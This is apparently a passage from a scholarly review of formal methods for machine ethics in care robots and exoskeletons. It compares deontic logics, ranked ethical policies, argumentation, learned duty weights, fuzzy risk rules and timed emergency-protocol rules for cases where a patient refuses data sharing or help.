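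Conditional obligations remove the contradiction. *OB(notify/divulge)* means only that the monitor notifies the patient in the best worlds where it shares the data. The best worlds overall contain no sharing and no notification, so the two duties no longer conflict. In *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, Prakken and Sergot argue that a conditional duty becomes unconditional only when its condition is objectively settled. A manufacturer that has decided to share the data still has a duty not to. Once the data have been shared, nobody can undo the breach, so the duty to notify becomes unconditional.

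The same approach works for the sick patient, although being sick breaches no obligation. In some of the worlds where the patient is sick, the monitor shares the data, and in others it withholds them. *OB(divulge/sick)* is true if sharing is better, and *OB(¬divulge/sick)* is true if withholding is better. If neither is better, the monitor may do either. This removes the contradiction, but only by requiring somebody to judge which kind of world is better, which is the moral question the designers started with. In their review of care robots, Leineweber and colleagues conclude that whether emergency care justifies the privacy risks of transmitting health data depends largely on one's ethical position.

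Designers who choose sharing should also decide whether an emergency is an exception to the refusal or a reason to breach it. Prakken and Sergot explain the difference with rules for holiday cottages. Fences are forbidden, but if an owner puts one up anyway, it must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has broken no rule, while an owner inland with a white fence still has to pay a fine. If emergencies are an exception, sharing the data does the patient no wrong. If sharing is a breach, the patient has a legitimate complaint and should at least learn what the monitor sent and to whom.

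For a competent patient who refused with emergencies in mind, the breach reading seems more honest, but a designer would need to build it in deliberately. If the ranking favours sharing, the duty to withhold disappears from the conditional model once the sickness is settled, and the model then contains no record of the refusal. An example in *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) suggests a way to recover that duty. A manager ought to review a budget, and ought not to submit it if she has not reviewed it. In the paper's system, the duty to review holds without assuming any facts, while the duty not to submit holds on the assumption that she did not review the budget. A designer could likewise work out the monitor's duties once without assuming the sickness, and record that the duty to withhold was among them.

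Logicians have not agreed on how to treat Chisholm's puzzle. Thomason argues that it has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how much an unconditional "ought" depends on context. Won argues in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* that approaches based on ranking worlds still misrepresent how people reason about broken duties. A care-robot team could reasonably use conditional obligations anyway, but should test them on its own cases first.

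### Alerting a human without sending the data

For the third case, Zafeirakopoulos and colleagues favour having the monitor signal a human supervisor, who would talk with the patient. They say this would not reveal the patient's health data, and that people have more ways of dealing with other people than a pre-programmed machine has. They leave the signal out of their formulas to show that machines may need human involvement.

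If the alert is added to the formulas, the rule *sick ∧ ¬divulge → ¬nr* still applies, so the patient is still at serious risk and the monitor still breaks *OB(nr)*. The alert helps only if the designers change the rule to *sick ∧ ¬divulge ∧ ¬alert → ¬nr* and assume that talking to the supervisor removes the risk. Sometimes it will, because the patient agrees to treatment, but the patient may also refuse again.

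The alert also leaks information, just as a robot's call for help discloses a fall. If the monitor sends it only when a patient who has refused to share data is very sick, a supervisor who knows this can infer the sickness without seeing any readings. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, formalizes this inference with a logic in which each action has a precondition, and the model after the action keeps only the worlds where that precondition was true. Before the alert, the supervisor considers it possible that the patient is sick or well. The alert's precondition is *sick ∧ ¬agreed*, so only the world where the patient is sick remains afterwards. The supervisor can also infer that the patient is not very sick if they know that the monitor has just checked and no alert arrives.

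The rehabilitation robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* raises the same issue. Patients' smartwatches send heart rate, activity and glucose data only to the robot, but it can alert staff to anomalies.

Whether an alert breaks the duty to the patient depends on what the patient refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a duty not to light a candle from a duty to make sure it stays unlit, which might mean locking it in a box. Similarly, a monitor might have a duty not to transmit readings, or a duty to make sure that nobody learns of the illness. An alert without readings is compatible with the first duty but not the second. The recipient also matters, since a patient who doesn't want a hospital to know might be happy for a daughter to know.

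A designer could make the alert less revealing by also sending it on some days when the patient is well. Suppose the patient has a 1% chance of being very sick on a given day, and the monitor sends an alert on every such day and on a random 10% of other days. When an alert arrives, the chance that the patient is very sick is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10), or about 9%. The supervisor learns much less, but makes about ten needless calls for every useful one and has less reason to hurry. If the monitor sent an alert every day, it would reveal nothing, and the supervisor would just call daily. That might suit a care home, where staff check on residents anyway, better than a service for people living alone.

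Asking the patient again doesn't compromise privacy, so the monitor should normally do that first. The patient could also decide at setup whether the monitor may send an alert that leaves out the readings. Neither step fully solves the problem if the patient forbids alerts and later cannot answer.

A better argument for the alert applies when the monitor is unsure whether the patient is sick. Cignarale's logic makes an action obligatory if its possible outcomes have the highest average value. One of the paper's examples is a well-known puzzle about ten miners, all trapped in one of two shafts. Rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and can block only one shaft against a flood. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. Blocking neither has the highest average value, even though blocking the right shaft would save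 one more miner.

An alert may be a similar compromise. Suppose a panel gives the monitor's possible outcomes these illustrative scores out of ten:

| Action | Patient sick | Patient well | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the data | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Alert a supervisor | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Do neither | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The alert has the best average score, though it is not the best action in either column. Cignarale's current system treats all possibilities as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a monitor that checks a mostly healthy person. With probabilities added, the alert scores best only when the chance of sickness is between 25% and 75%. Below 25% the monitor should neither send an alert nor share the data, and above 75% it should share the data. On this view the alert trades some privacy for some safety, and designers should describe it to patients that way.

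*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) leaves a similar decision to the machine. In its example, a patient tells an AI therapist about a plan to go to the park and self-harm, and asks it not to intervene. The system's moral rules allow it either to report the danger or to respect the request, and give neither option priority. A separate decision-making module then chooses, and may estimate how real the danger is. The module can take more of the situation into account than a fixed rule can, but the readable moral rules no longer explain the choice in the case where a patient would most want an explanation.

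### Whether sharing makes the patient safe

The assumption *divulge → nr* also needs scrutiny. Zafeirakopoulos and colleagues justify it by saying that once the data reach the health centre, the patient is the centre's responsibility. But this gives *nr* two meanings. In *sick ∧ ¬divulge → ¬nr*, it concerns the patient's safety, while in *divulge → nr*, it means that the monitor has completed its task. Because *sick*, *divulge* and *¬nr* together contradict the model's rules, the model cannot describe a patient who is still waiting for an ambulance two hours after the data reached the hospital, or one whose data nobody reads until morning.

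Without this assumption, sharing the data in the third case could break both duties, by exposing the data and still leaving the patient in danger, while withholding it would break only the safety duty. The case for overriding a refusal therefore depends partly on how reliably the health centre responds. A designer should find that out before allowing a monitor to override a refusal.

If the slash in the checking rule, *check → sick/¬sick*, means "or", the rule is true by logic alone, since everyone is either very sick or not. It doesn't guarantee that the check is accurate, and no rule requires the monitor to check at all. A more useful model would have separate propositions for "the patient is sick" and "the monitor's reading indicates sickness". It could represent a false alarm, in which the monitor overrides the refusal of a patient who was never in danger.

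## Ranking duties that conflict: priorities, arguments, learned weights and degrees

A monitor whose sick patient has refused to share data will break a duty whatever it does, so somebody has to decide which breach is worse. The most direct way to record that decision is an ethical policy, a set of ethical rules ranked by how bad it is to break each one. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster set out the idea for unmanned aircraft in a 2016 article, and other researchers have since adapted it or looked for less rigid alternatives.

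### An ordered list of principles

Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the 2016 definitions in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. *Eφ* means that *φ* is an ethical principle in force, so the machine treats it as unethical to cause *¬φ* or let it happen. A policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ ranks them all, with ties allowed.

In this order, *Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂* means that breaking *φ₁* is no worse than breaking *φ₂*, so the "greatest" principles matter least. In the aircraft's policy, "do not damage property" is the greatest and "do not harm people" the smallest. A dummy principle, *Eφ₀*, which nothing can break, ranks above them all.

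Planning software proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would break. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, compares any two plans as follows:

1. A plan that breaks a principle is worse than a plan that breaks none.
2. If both break principles, set aside those that both break. The worse plan is the one whose most serious remaining violation is graver.
3. If those violations are equally grave, the plan that breaks more principles is worse.

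*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier version of the work by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, gives the example of an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning left or right may damage the aircraft. Turning left may also hit the runway lights, and turning right may also hit a member of staff. Continuing may hit a manned aircraft that is crossing the runway. The policy ranks harms from least to most serious: damage to the unmanned aircraft itself, to airport hardware, to people and to manned aircraft. Continuing breaks only one principle, but it is the most serious one, so both turns are preferable. The aircraft turns left because hitting the lights is less serious than hitting a person.

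In the paper's text, a higher number marks a graver violation, but the program listing for this example gives the manned aircraft a 1 and the unmanned aircraft's own bodywork a 4. Under the paper's definition, those numbers would send the unmanned aircraft straight on. This is probably only a printing error, since the researchers report that their aircraft turned left, but a care robot given a reversed ranking would follow it.

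### The refusing patient under two orderings

Suppose the woman on the bathroom floor is conscious, refuses a call for help, and had earlier refused to share health data. To keep the example small, assume that news of the fall is not itself health data. The robot has three plans:

| Plan | Principles broken |
|---|---|
| Wait and keep asking | Keep her safe |
| Call, and report only the fall | Respect her refusal of a call |
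| Call, and send her medical record | Respect her refusal of a call; keep her data private |

If the panel ranks compromising her safety as the worst violation, followed by overriding her refusal and then exposing her data, the robot calls and reports only the fall. If the panel ranks overriding her refusal as worse than compromising her safety, the robot waits. Under both rankings, sending her record is worse than calling without it, because both plans override her refusal but sending the record also exposes her data.

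If the panel ranks safety and her refusal as equally serious, waiting and the plain call tie, and the policy permits either. The software then selects one using some tie-break rule, perhaps the order in which a programmer typed the plans.

The labels on the plans matter as much as the ranking. Suppose she has a dangerous allergy that the ambulance crew would learn about only from her record. Then the plain call also leaves her unsafe, and a robot that puts safety first sends the record. Dennis and colleagues wrote the planners for their scenarios by hand and built in the labels, but a care robot would have to work out for itself whether a plan leaves someone in danger, which requires a medical prediction.

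A strict ranking also prevents any number of lesser breaches from outweighing one graver breach. A robot that puts safety first would therefore call for help, unlock the front door and stream video of the bathroom if it needed all three to keep her safe. Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. The robot could therefore give a bruised knee and a broken hip the same label, in which case it would override her refusal for either.

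However, the approach keeps a record that the conditional obligations discussed earlier can lose. Dennis and colleagues point out that all their principles are in force at once, unlike contrary-to-duty rules. When the robot calls, its chosen plan still carries the label "respect her refusal of a call", so the robot can tell her afterwards which of her wishes it overrode and which principle it followed instead.

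In their design, the machine follows ordinary plans, which its makers have already checked, and uses the ranking to compare principles only when it has no plan or a plan has failed. A care robot could likewise run its normal routine for responding to a fall and use the ranking only if the user's refusal blocks that routine.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that the 2016 approach assumes a single foreseen context and a single applicable plan. This seems too harsh, since the aircraft chooses among several plans and the earlier version has a separate policy for each phase of flight, such as take-off, cruise and landing. But someone had to list those phases, and no panel will foresee everything that happens in a home, including visitors, bad nights and arguments with a daughter.

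### Arguments for and against

A ranked list shows which principle took priority, but not why anyone thought it applied. Almpani, Stefaneas and Frangos (2022) try to add these reasons in *Argumentation-Based Logic for Ethical Decision Making*. Their Moral Argumentative Proof-Events Calculus (MAPEC) replaces each bare principle with an argument, which they call an ethical event. It consists of data *Φ*, an ethical claim *c*, and a warrant *w* that licenses the step from the data to the claim. One side can support a claim and the other can attack it, and the notation records the context and time of each move.

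The same three researchers applied their approach to data privacy in wearable robots in 2023. A simple case shows what arguments could contribute there. An exoskeleton's sensors pick up an irregular heartbeat in a wearer who has refused to share data:

| Time | Move | Data | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support for "keep the data private" | The wearer refused at setup | People decide who sees their health data |
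| 2 | Attack | The heartbeat is irregular | Delay can be fatal |
| 3 | Support | The wearer is alert, knows about the reading and refuses again | An informed refusal outweighs an old one |

A wearer who disagrees with the outcome can see whether to dispute the data (the sensor had slipped) or the warrant (this irregularity is harmless). If the wearer were alone and unconscious, the third move would not be available and the attack would stand. When both sides have a sound argument, their claims still need ranking, which MAPEC does with an ethical policy adapted from the 2016 article.

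### A fault in MAPEC's ordering

As printed, the adapted ordering does not work. Each scenario *Lᵢ* has a set of events *Vᵢ*. The operation *Higher(V)* picks the members of *V* that are ≥ all the others, and *Vⱼ \ Vᵢ* means whatever is in *Vⱼ* but not in *Vᵢ*. Scenario *Lᵢ* is more ethical than *Lⱼ* if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. *Vᵢ* is empty and *Vⱼ* is not.
2. *e₁ ≥ e₂* for every *e₁* in *Higher(Vⱼ \ Vᵢ)* and every *e₂* in *Higher(Vᵢ \ Vⱼ)*.
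3. Those events are equal in rank, and *Higher(Vⱼ \ Vᵢ)* has fewer members than *Higher(Vᵢ \ Vⱼ)*.

It is unclear what *V* contains. Its formula covers events that support a principle, but the surrounding text also includes violations, and the explanation of condition 3 is about violations.

The two readings lead to opposite recommendations for the exoskeleton. Suppose that, under the policy, endangering the wearer is worse than exposing the data. In MAPEC's notation, as in the 2016 article, this is written privacy ≥ safety. If *V* contains the principles an action supports, it is {safety} for sharing and {privacy} for withholding, so condition 2 favours sharing, as intended. If *V* contains the principles an action violates, the two sets are swapped and condition 2 favours withholding.

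The supporting reading fails on condition 1 because a switched-off exoskeleton supports no principle, so its set is empty and it beats both alternatives. Condition 1 makes sense on the violations reading, but conditions 2 and 3 then favor the graver violation and the larger number of violations.

Most of the trouble seems to come from the direction of the order. Almpani and colleagues define ≥ as Dennis and Fisher do, so that greater events are less serious to violate. But they put the dummy event below all the others (*e > e₀*), whereas Dennis and Fisher put it above them. They also describe *Higher* as a guide to the more important events, although under their definition it selects the events that are least serious to violate.

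The dummy event, *Higher* and condition 1 work as intended if ≥ means "at least as bad to violate" and *V* contains only violations. Condition 2 also needs > in place of ≥, because otherwise two scenarios with equally grave violations would each be more ethical than the other. Condition 3 needs its comparison reversed, so that the scenario with fewer violations counts as more ethical. The repaired version is close to Dennis's three steps, except that it breaks ties by counting only the gravest violations.

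No device has misbehaved because of this, since Almpani and colleagues report no program and leave the algorithms to future work. But a programmer who implemented the conditions as written would build a bad exoskeleton, and a wearer who had read the paper's prose would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Learning the order from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had a machine learn how to rank duties from examples. Their early medical advice program dealt with patients who refuse treatment. According to Nallur, it drew general rules from training cases, and the aim was to produce rules that biomedical ethicists would accept. If a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life, perhaps without foreseeing the consequences, the program advises the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, but the nurse is free to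 ignore this advice. Nallur reports that the Andersons built the program as a proof of concept and never tested it with users in the setting it was meant for.

Their later system, GenEth, applies to any domain for which ethicists supply judgements. Dennis and Fisher (2018) explain its method in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. The system identifies the ethical features of a situation, such as possible harm, and turns each into a duty to minimise or maximise it. Every action gets a score on every duty. To compare two actions, GenEth subtracts one set of scores from the other and checks the differences against a principle, a set of inequalities that machine learning has fitted to the ethicists' verdicts. For example, a principle might prefer an action that is more than two points worse on privacy if the alternative is more than one point worse on safety.

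Suppose the woman on the floor has refused a call, and her robot scores three actions from −2 to +2. These numbers are only an illustration:

| Action | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | +2 |
| Ask again | 0 | +1 |
| Notify an overseer | +2 | −1 |

Suppose also that the learned principle prefers one action to another if either of these is true:

- It is at least 3 points better on preventing harm.
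- It is at least 1 point better on autonomy and no more than 2 points worse on preventing harm.

Notifying scores 4 points higher on harm than accepting her refusal, so the robot should notify. If she had only stumbled, accepting might score 0 on harm and notifying +1. Accepting would then be 3 points better on autonomy and only 1 point worse on harm, so the robot should accept her refusal. The principle takes the size of the danger into account, which a simple ordered list of duties cannot do.

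However, the robot has more than two actions to choose from. In *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz have it sort all its actions using the learned principle and perform the top one. In the table, accepting beats asking again because it is 1 point better on autonomy and only 2 points worse on harm. Asking again beats notifying for a similar reason. But notifying beats accepting, so the three actions form a circle, and the robot's choice depends on which pair the sorting program compares first. The Andersons' own principle may well contain no circles, but inequalities of this kind don't rule them out, so designers should check for them before putting a learned principle in a robot.

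*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated robot and a real one that run on such a principle. In the version that Dennis and Fisher examined, the software controls a simulated Nao, a small humanoid. It chooses among six actions, including charging the robot, reminding a patient about medicine and notifying an overseer of a problem. It scores each action on eight features, including harm, good, autonomy, kept commitments and the robot's readiness. Readiness belongs with the other features because a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone.

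*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) summarises the Andersons' proposal to evaluate such machines with an "ethical Turing test". The machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. This is a reasonable test of whether the learning worked, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because a machine trained on ethicists' verdicts would also reproduce any professional habits they share. The test also does not check the scoring, so a robot that passes can still apply a sound principle to the wrong numbers if it mistakes a broken hip for a stumble.

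### Degrees of risk

Dyoub and Lisi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, because there is no exact point at which a patient's condition changes from "mild" to "severe". For example, a severity of 6.5 out of 10 might count as both medium and high, each to degree 0.5.

Their case is a competent adult who refuses medicine from a care robot. The robot supplies two numbers from 0 to 10, for the severity of the patient's illness and for their mental condition. The software converts each number into degrees of three categories, applies rules that experts wrote, and combines the results into a risk of physical harm between 0% and 100%. Further rules turn low, medium or high risk into an action. Together the rules amount to this:

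| Severity | Mental condition good | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept the refusal | Accept | Accept |
| Medium | Accept | Try again later | Try again now |
| High | Try again later | Try again now | Try again now |

No action in the table overrides the patient's decision, and the robot never tells a doctor, so the model ranks only how hard to press the patient. The robot still presses fairly hard, because the table never gives "accept" for a patient in good mental condition with a severe illness, even though the case describes the patient as competent. The rules also don't count earlier refusals, so if the inputs stay high, the robot tries again immediately after each one. Menon and colleagues' hazard analysis gives reason to worry about repeated "are you sure?" prompts, which a user lying on the floor could face under these rules.

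Dyoub and Lisi check the rules by translating them into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram of places and transitions. Each place stands for a statement, such as "risk is high", and each transition stands for a rule. When a rule's conditions have tokens, the transition fires and puts a token on its conclusion. The six original rules become twelve simpler ones, and a graph of the states that the net can reach exposes four kinds of error:

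- Incompleteness: a rule needs a fact that nothing supplies, or leads nowhere.
- Inconsistency: the rules reach contradictory conclusions.
- Circularity: a chain of rules leads back to its own start.
- Redundancy: one rule repeats or includes another.

The patient model has none of these, but it would still have none if somebody swapped "accept" and "try again now", because the check covers only the structure of the rules.

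To check the model's content, Dyoub and Lisi compare it with a reference model that they discussed with domain experts. They found that the robot had ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, so they added these and then tested two cases. Each rule has a certainty factor, which expresses confidence in the rule. The degree of the rule's conclusion is this factor multiplied by the degree of its weakest condition. For a patient whose severity is high to degree 0.9 and whose mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, the weakest condition is 0.8 and the certainty factor is 0.9, so the degree of high risk is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The reference value is 0.70, so the model passes.

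The other patient has an illness of medium severity, a good mental condition and medium long-term consequences, and the reference model requires "try again later" with a degree above 0.70. The tested model reaches only 0.64, so it fails. Dyoub and Lisi take this as a sign that the model has errors to correct. Their calculation also leaves out the certainty factor of the last rule, which would lower the result to about 0.51. No patient of this type could pass, because two rules with factors of 0.80 give at most 0.64 even when all three inputs are certain. The failure therefore comes from how the experts' confidence figures combine and has little to do with how to treat the patient.

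Graded inputs keep a robot from changing its assessment of a patient just because a reading moved from 6.9 to 7.0. A cut-off remains, however, because the robot must still either accept the refusal or ask again. The researchers have built only the risk module so far and have not tested the approach on a real patient or a fall.

### A robot with adjustable character

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) starts instead from virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character behind it and holds that people learn to act well from good examples. The simulated robot's character has three settings: how much weight it gives to a resident's autonomy, how much weight it gives to wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. Its examples are cases judged by a practitioner with over ten years' experience in elder care.

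The robot also has two fixed rules. It must not disobey the resident, and it must tell a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. It may make an exception to a rule only if the practitioner's judgements of the most similar cases support this and the action fits its character.

Ramanayake and Nallur ran four characters through six cases of missed medicine, which differed in the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed. When the medicine was something like a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier dose, character mattered:

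- A robot that valued autonomy and tolerated risk reminded the resident twice more, then recorded the missed dose.
- A cautious robot that valued autonomy simply kept reminding.
- A robot that valued wellbeing alerted a care worker after the resident had twice failed to follow through.

When missing a dose could be fatal, all four characters alerted a care worker at the first failure. Even the character that most favoured autonomy did so, because none of the practitioner's judgements supported bending the rule. The character settings therefore operate only within limits set by the practitioner.

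Two ethicists gave the robots 48 ratings on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5. Only one rating was below 3, a 2 for a robot that kept asking about a minor medicine. The researchers had asked the ethicists to take into account each robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion, so a high rating partly means that the robot behaved as configured.

### Who sets the ranking, and who can inspect it

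All of these systems contain a judgement about when to override a refusal, or how hard to push against one. They differ in whose judgement it is and whether a patient or clinician could find it:

| Approach | Who sets the ranking | What a patient or clinician can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical policy | Whoever orders the list; for the aircraft, the researchers | A short list, but not easily the predictions behind each plan's labels |
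| MAPEC | Whoever ranks the arguments in each context | The reasons on both sides, though the printed ordering needs repair |
| The Andersons' robot | Ethicists, through their verdicts on cases | The scores and the inequality that decided the matter |
| Fuzzy model | The experts who write the rules and certainty factors | Readable rules; the effect of the numbers is harder to see |
| Adjustable character | Designers, the practitioner and whoever chooses the settings | The settings, the most similar cases and a standard explanation |

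The ordered list is the easiest for a patient to read and correct. She can see "her refusal" below "her safety" and ask to have them swapped. GenEth can show how two actions compared on each duty, but few patients could tell from a set of inequalities what the robot would do in a given situation. The adjustable robot has simple controls, but its designers fixed the autonomy scores at −0.7 for reporting a resident and +0.5 for quietly recording the missed dose. A resident who thinks reporting deserves a lower score cannot change it.

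A person can read a ranking without understanding it, as Dennis and Fisher found with a smart home that was supposed to evacuate its occupants in a fire. The home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The researchers gave the occupants' safety a value of +10 and switched-on lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. At night people needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights counted as a bad means to a good end and the home did not evacuate anyone.

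Every number in that model looks sensible, and stakeholders would probably have approved it. Even the designers missed the consequence, and at first they could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher conclude that stakeholder approval cannot replace testing, and they recommend checking specific scenarios in which people already know what the machine should do.

Scenarios would also suit patients better than lists or inequalities. When the woman sets up her robot, a nurse could show her what it would do in six short cases. If she objected to one, the nurse could change the ranking and run all six again, since the change may make the robot act worse in another case. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes a configurable order of priorities that could help here. It comes with explanations of how it resolved a conflict.

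Dennis and Fisher suggest a further safeguard for machines that learn their users' values over time. Such a machine could retest itself against standard scenarios and flag any preference that seems contrary to standard ethics. It might flag the preference of a woman who has thought about it and would rather lie on the floor than go back to hospital. She can still set the ranking herself if a person then comes to talk to her, but if the software restores the default without telling her, whoever wrote the standard scenarios has set it instead.

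## Emergency protocols as timed rules with exceptions

A ranking of duties determines only which duty a robot should break. Designers use an emergency protocol to specify how soon the robot should call for help, how long it should wait for an answer, and what it should do if the call fails. The protocol is a fixed sequence in which the robot detects danger, confirms it, raises an alert, acts, and switches to a fallback if a step fails.

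### The parts of a protocol

Each part of the sequence has a counterpart in a formal model:

| Part | Form in the model | Example after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An event | The robot detects a person on the floor |
| Confirmation | A measure (a value the robot reads) | Whether the person agrees to a call |
| Alert | A response, an event that the robot must bring about | The robot calls emergency support |
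| Action | Another response | The robot unlocks the front door |
| Deadline | A time limit on a response | The call goes out within four minutes |
| Fallback | A second response, due if the first misses its deadline | The robot sounds a loud alarm |

In an emergency, a mobile robot can often alert a human and leave any physical action to people. An exoskeleton may be holding its wearer up when the emergency begins, so it cannot rely on an alert alone.

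Confirmation is the hardest part to model. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, treat a measure as a query whose answer is always available at once. That works for a thermometer, but an injured person may need half a minute to answer a question. If the robot reads "the user agrees" at the moment of detection, it gets the value stored before anyone asked. Calinescu and colleagues add that engineers must decide how often to refresh the stored answer, because a person's consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second.

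### When stopping is dangerous

The last fallback for many machines is to switch off. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on AI models, summarises the three kinds of stop in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately, without controlling the motion.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
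- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Emergency stops must generally be category 0 or 1. The standard makes an exception if keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine keeps checking that it is standing still.

Cutting the power is a safe way to stop machines that are harmless without it, but a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), no machinery standard governs how legged robots stop. The humanoid in that study appears to keep its power on to reach and hold a standstill. The researchers could not classify the stop with certainty because the robot's internal stopping behaviour lay outside the part of the system they could certify.

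An exoskeleton has the same problem. If an emergency protocol cuts power to the exoskeleton's legs, they may fold and make a paralysed wearer fall. Some manufacturers prevent this by making certain joints lock when the power fails. The EksoNR and Phoenix exoskeletons both lock the knees and leave the hips free, according to summaries of their US regulatory clearances by Innolitics (2020) and Innolitics (2019). Locked knees can keep a standing wearer's legs from folding. An FDA reviewer's slides list a fail-safe mode for loss of balance or malfunction among the common features of such devices.

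The patent *US 12,390,390 B2* (USPTO, 2025) describes a "controlled collapse" for an exoskeleton. When a fault makes the exoskeleton start to fall, a circuit connects the motor's two terminals through a low impedance. The motor then resists being turned, so the wearer should sink to the ground rather than drop.

Locking can also be the wrong response. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), volunteers acted out an accident in which an exoskeleton lost power while its wearer was lifting a box. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to stop the device from freezing under load. The safe state therefore depends on which joints the device moves and what they are carrying. A model should define it as a specific position or behaviour rather than as "off".

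For robots that lift patients, *ARC-2* (2026) proposes a gradual withdrawal of control. The robot first reduces its speed and autonomy to the minimum it needs, then finishes the current movement, for example by returning the patient to a supported position. It loses further authority to act only after that. This fits the European AI Act, which calls for a stop procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state". However, the proposal also allows an immediate category 0 stop if the robot breaches a hard safety limit, whatever it is doing. If the robot is holding a patient, this could cause the drop that the gradual procedure avoids, so engineers would need to know what the arms do without power.

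### What the care-robot standards cover

The main safety standard for non-medical care robots is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), usually called ISO 13482. It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It sets requirements for inherently safe design, protective measures and information for use, which means designers should remove hazards if they can, guard against those they can't remove, and tell users about any remaining risk.

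The second edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* has reached the final-draft stage and will replace the first. The earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has a chapter on wearable robots that covers hazards including loss of power, mechanical instability, excessive assistive force and movement beyond a joint's natural range. For most of these hazards, the draft has separate sections on design, safeguards and information for users. For loss of power or shutdown, it has only general requirements and inherently safe design. This makes sense because software safeguards stop working when the computer loses power.

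The draft also has sections on how robots stop, their autonomous decisions and data privacy. But it mainly concerns people's safety and excludes medical robots, so it would not cover an exoskeleton that a regulator has cleared as a medical device. A designer can use the draft to plan how a non-medical exoskeleton lowers its wearer into a chair. SLEEC rules address questions such as whether the exoskeleton may then call a doctor against the wearer's wishes.

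### When, then, within, unless

Getir Yaman and colleagues developed their rule language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred it to the "if-then-else" style of ordinary programming. Authors first list the events and measures that their rules will use. By convention, the names of events start with a capital letter and those of measures with a small one. A measure can be a yes-or-no value, a number or a point on a scale such as light, moderate and strong. The rules then combine these with five keywords:

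- **when** introduces the event that triggers the rule, and sometimes a condition on measures.
- **then** introduces the response, an event that must happen or must not happen.
- **within** sets a time limit.
- **otherwise** introduces a fallback for a missed time limit.
- **unless** introduces an exception, which may have a response of its own.

A rule takes effect only when its trigger occurs. Once the robot has responded, the rule is inactive until the next trigger. A response that forbids an event must have a time limit, because otherwise a single trigger would block that event forever.

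Suppose an exoskeleton's sensors suggest that a standing wearer is about to faint. An illustrative rule might be:

```
when WearerFaint then SeatWearer within 20 seconds
    otherwise LockKnees within 1 second
```

This rule helps only while the exoskeleton's computer is running. If the battery has failed, the computer cannot count the 20 seconds, so the device still needs a mechanical or electrical fail-safe.

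The same keywords can represent the wait for a person's answer, which a measure cannot do:

```
when HumanOnFloor then AskUser within 10 seconds
when AskUser then UserAnswers within 30 seconds
    otherwise CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

Under these two rules, if the person stays silent, the robot calls within 100 seconds of detecting them. Further rules would cover answers of "yes" and "no". The Apple Watch also waits a fixed time before it calls, but the robot's time limits are written in a form that a clinician could read and challenge.

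The formal model measures time in ticks, and their length affects how precisely it can enforce a deadline. With one-minute ticks, "within 4 minutes" allows up to four ticks between the trigger and the response. If the robot detects the fall just after a tick, it can call almost five minutes later and still satisfy the rule. One-second ticks reduce this error to less than a second.

A missing time limit causes more trouble because its meaning varies between papers. Getir Yaman and colleagues let a response without a limit happen at any later time. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) omits the limit when it is zero, so the same wording in its notation requires an immediate response.

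*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a robot that detects a fallen user must call emergency support within two minutes. If the emergency level is above L4, the robot must still call, but the rule states no time limit. This exception was presumably meant to produce a faster call, which it would if a missing limit meant zero. But the tool builds on the formal model in which a missing limit means "at any time", so only the worst emergencies have no deadline. Rule writers can avoid this problem by giving every response an explicit limit.

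### The ALMI robot's three rules

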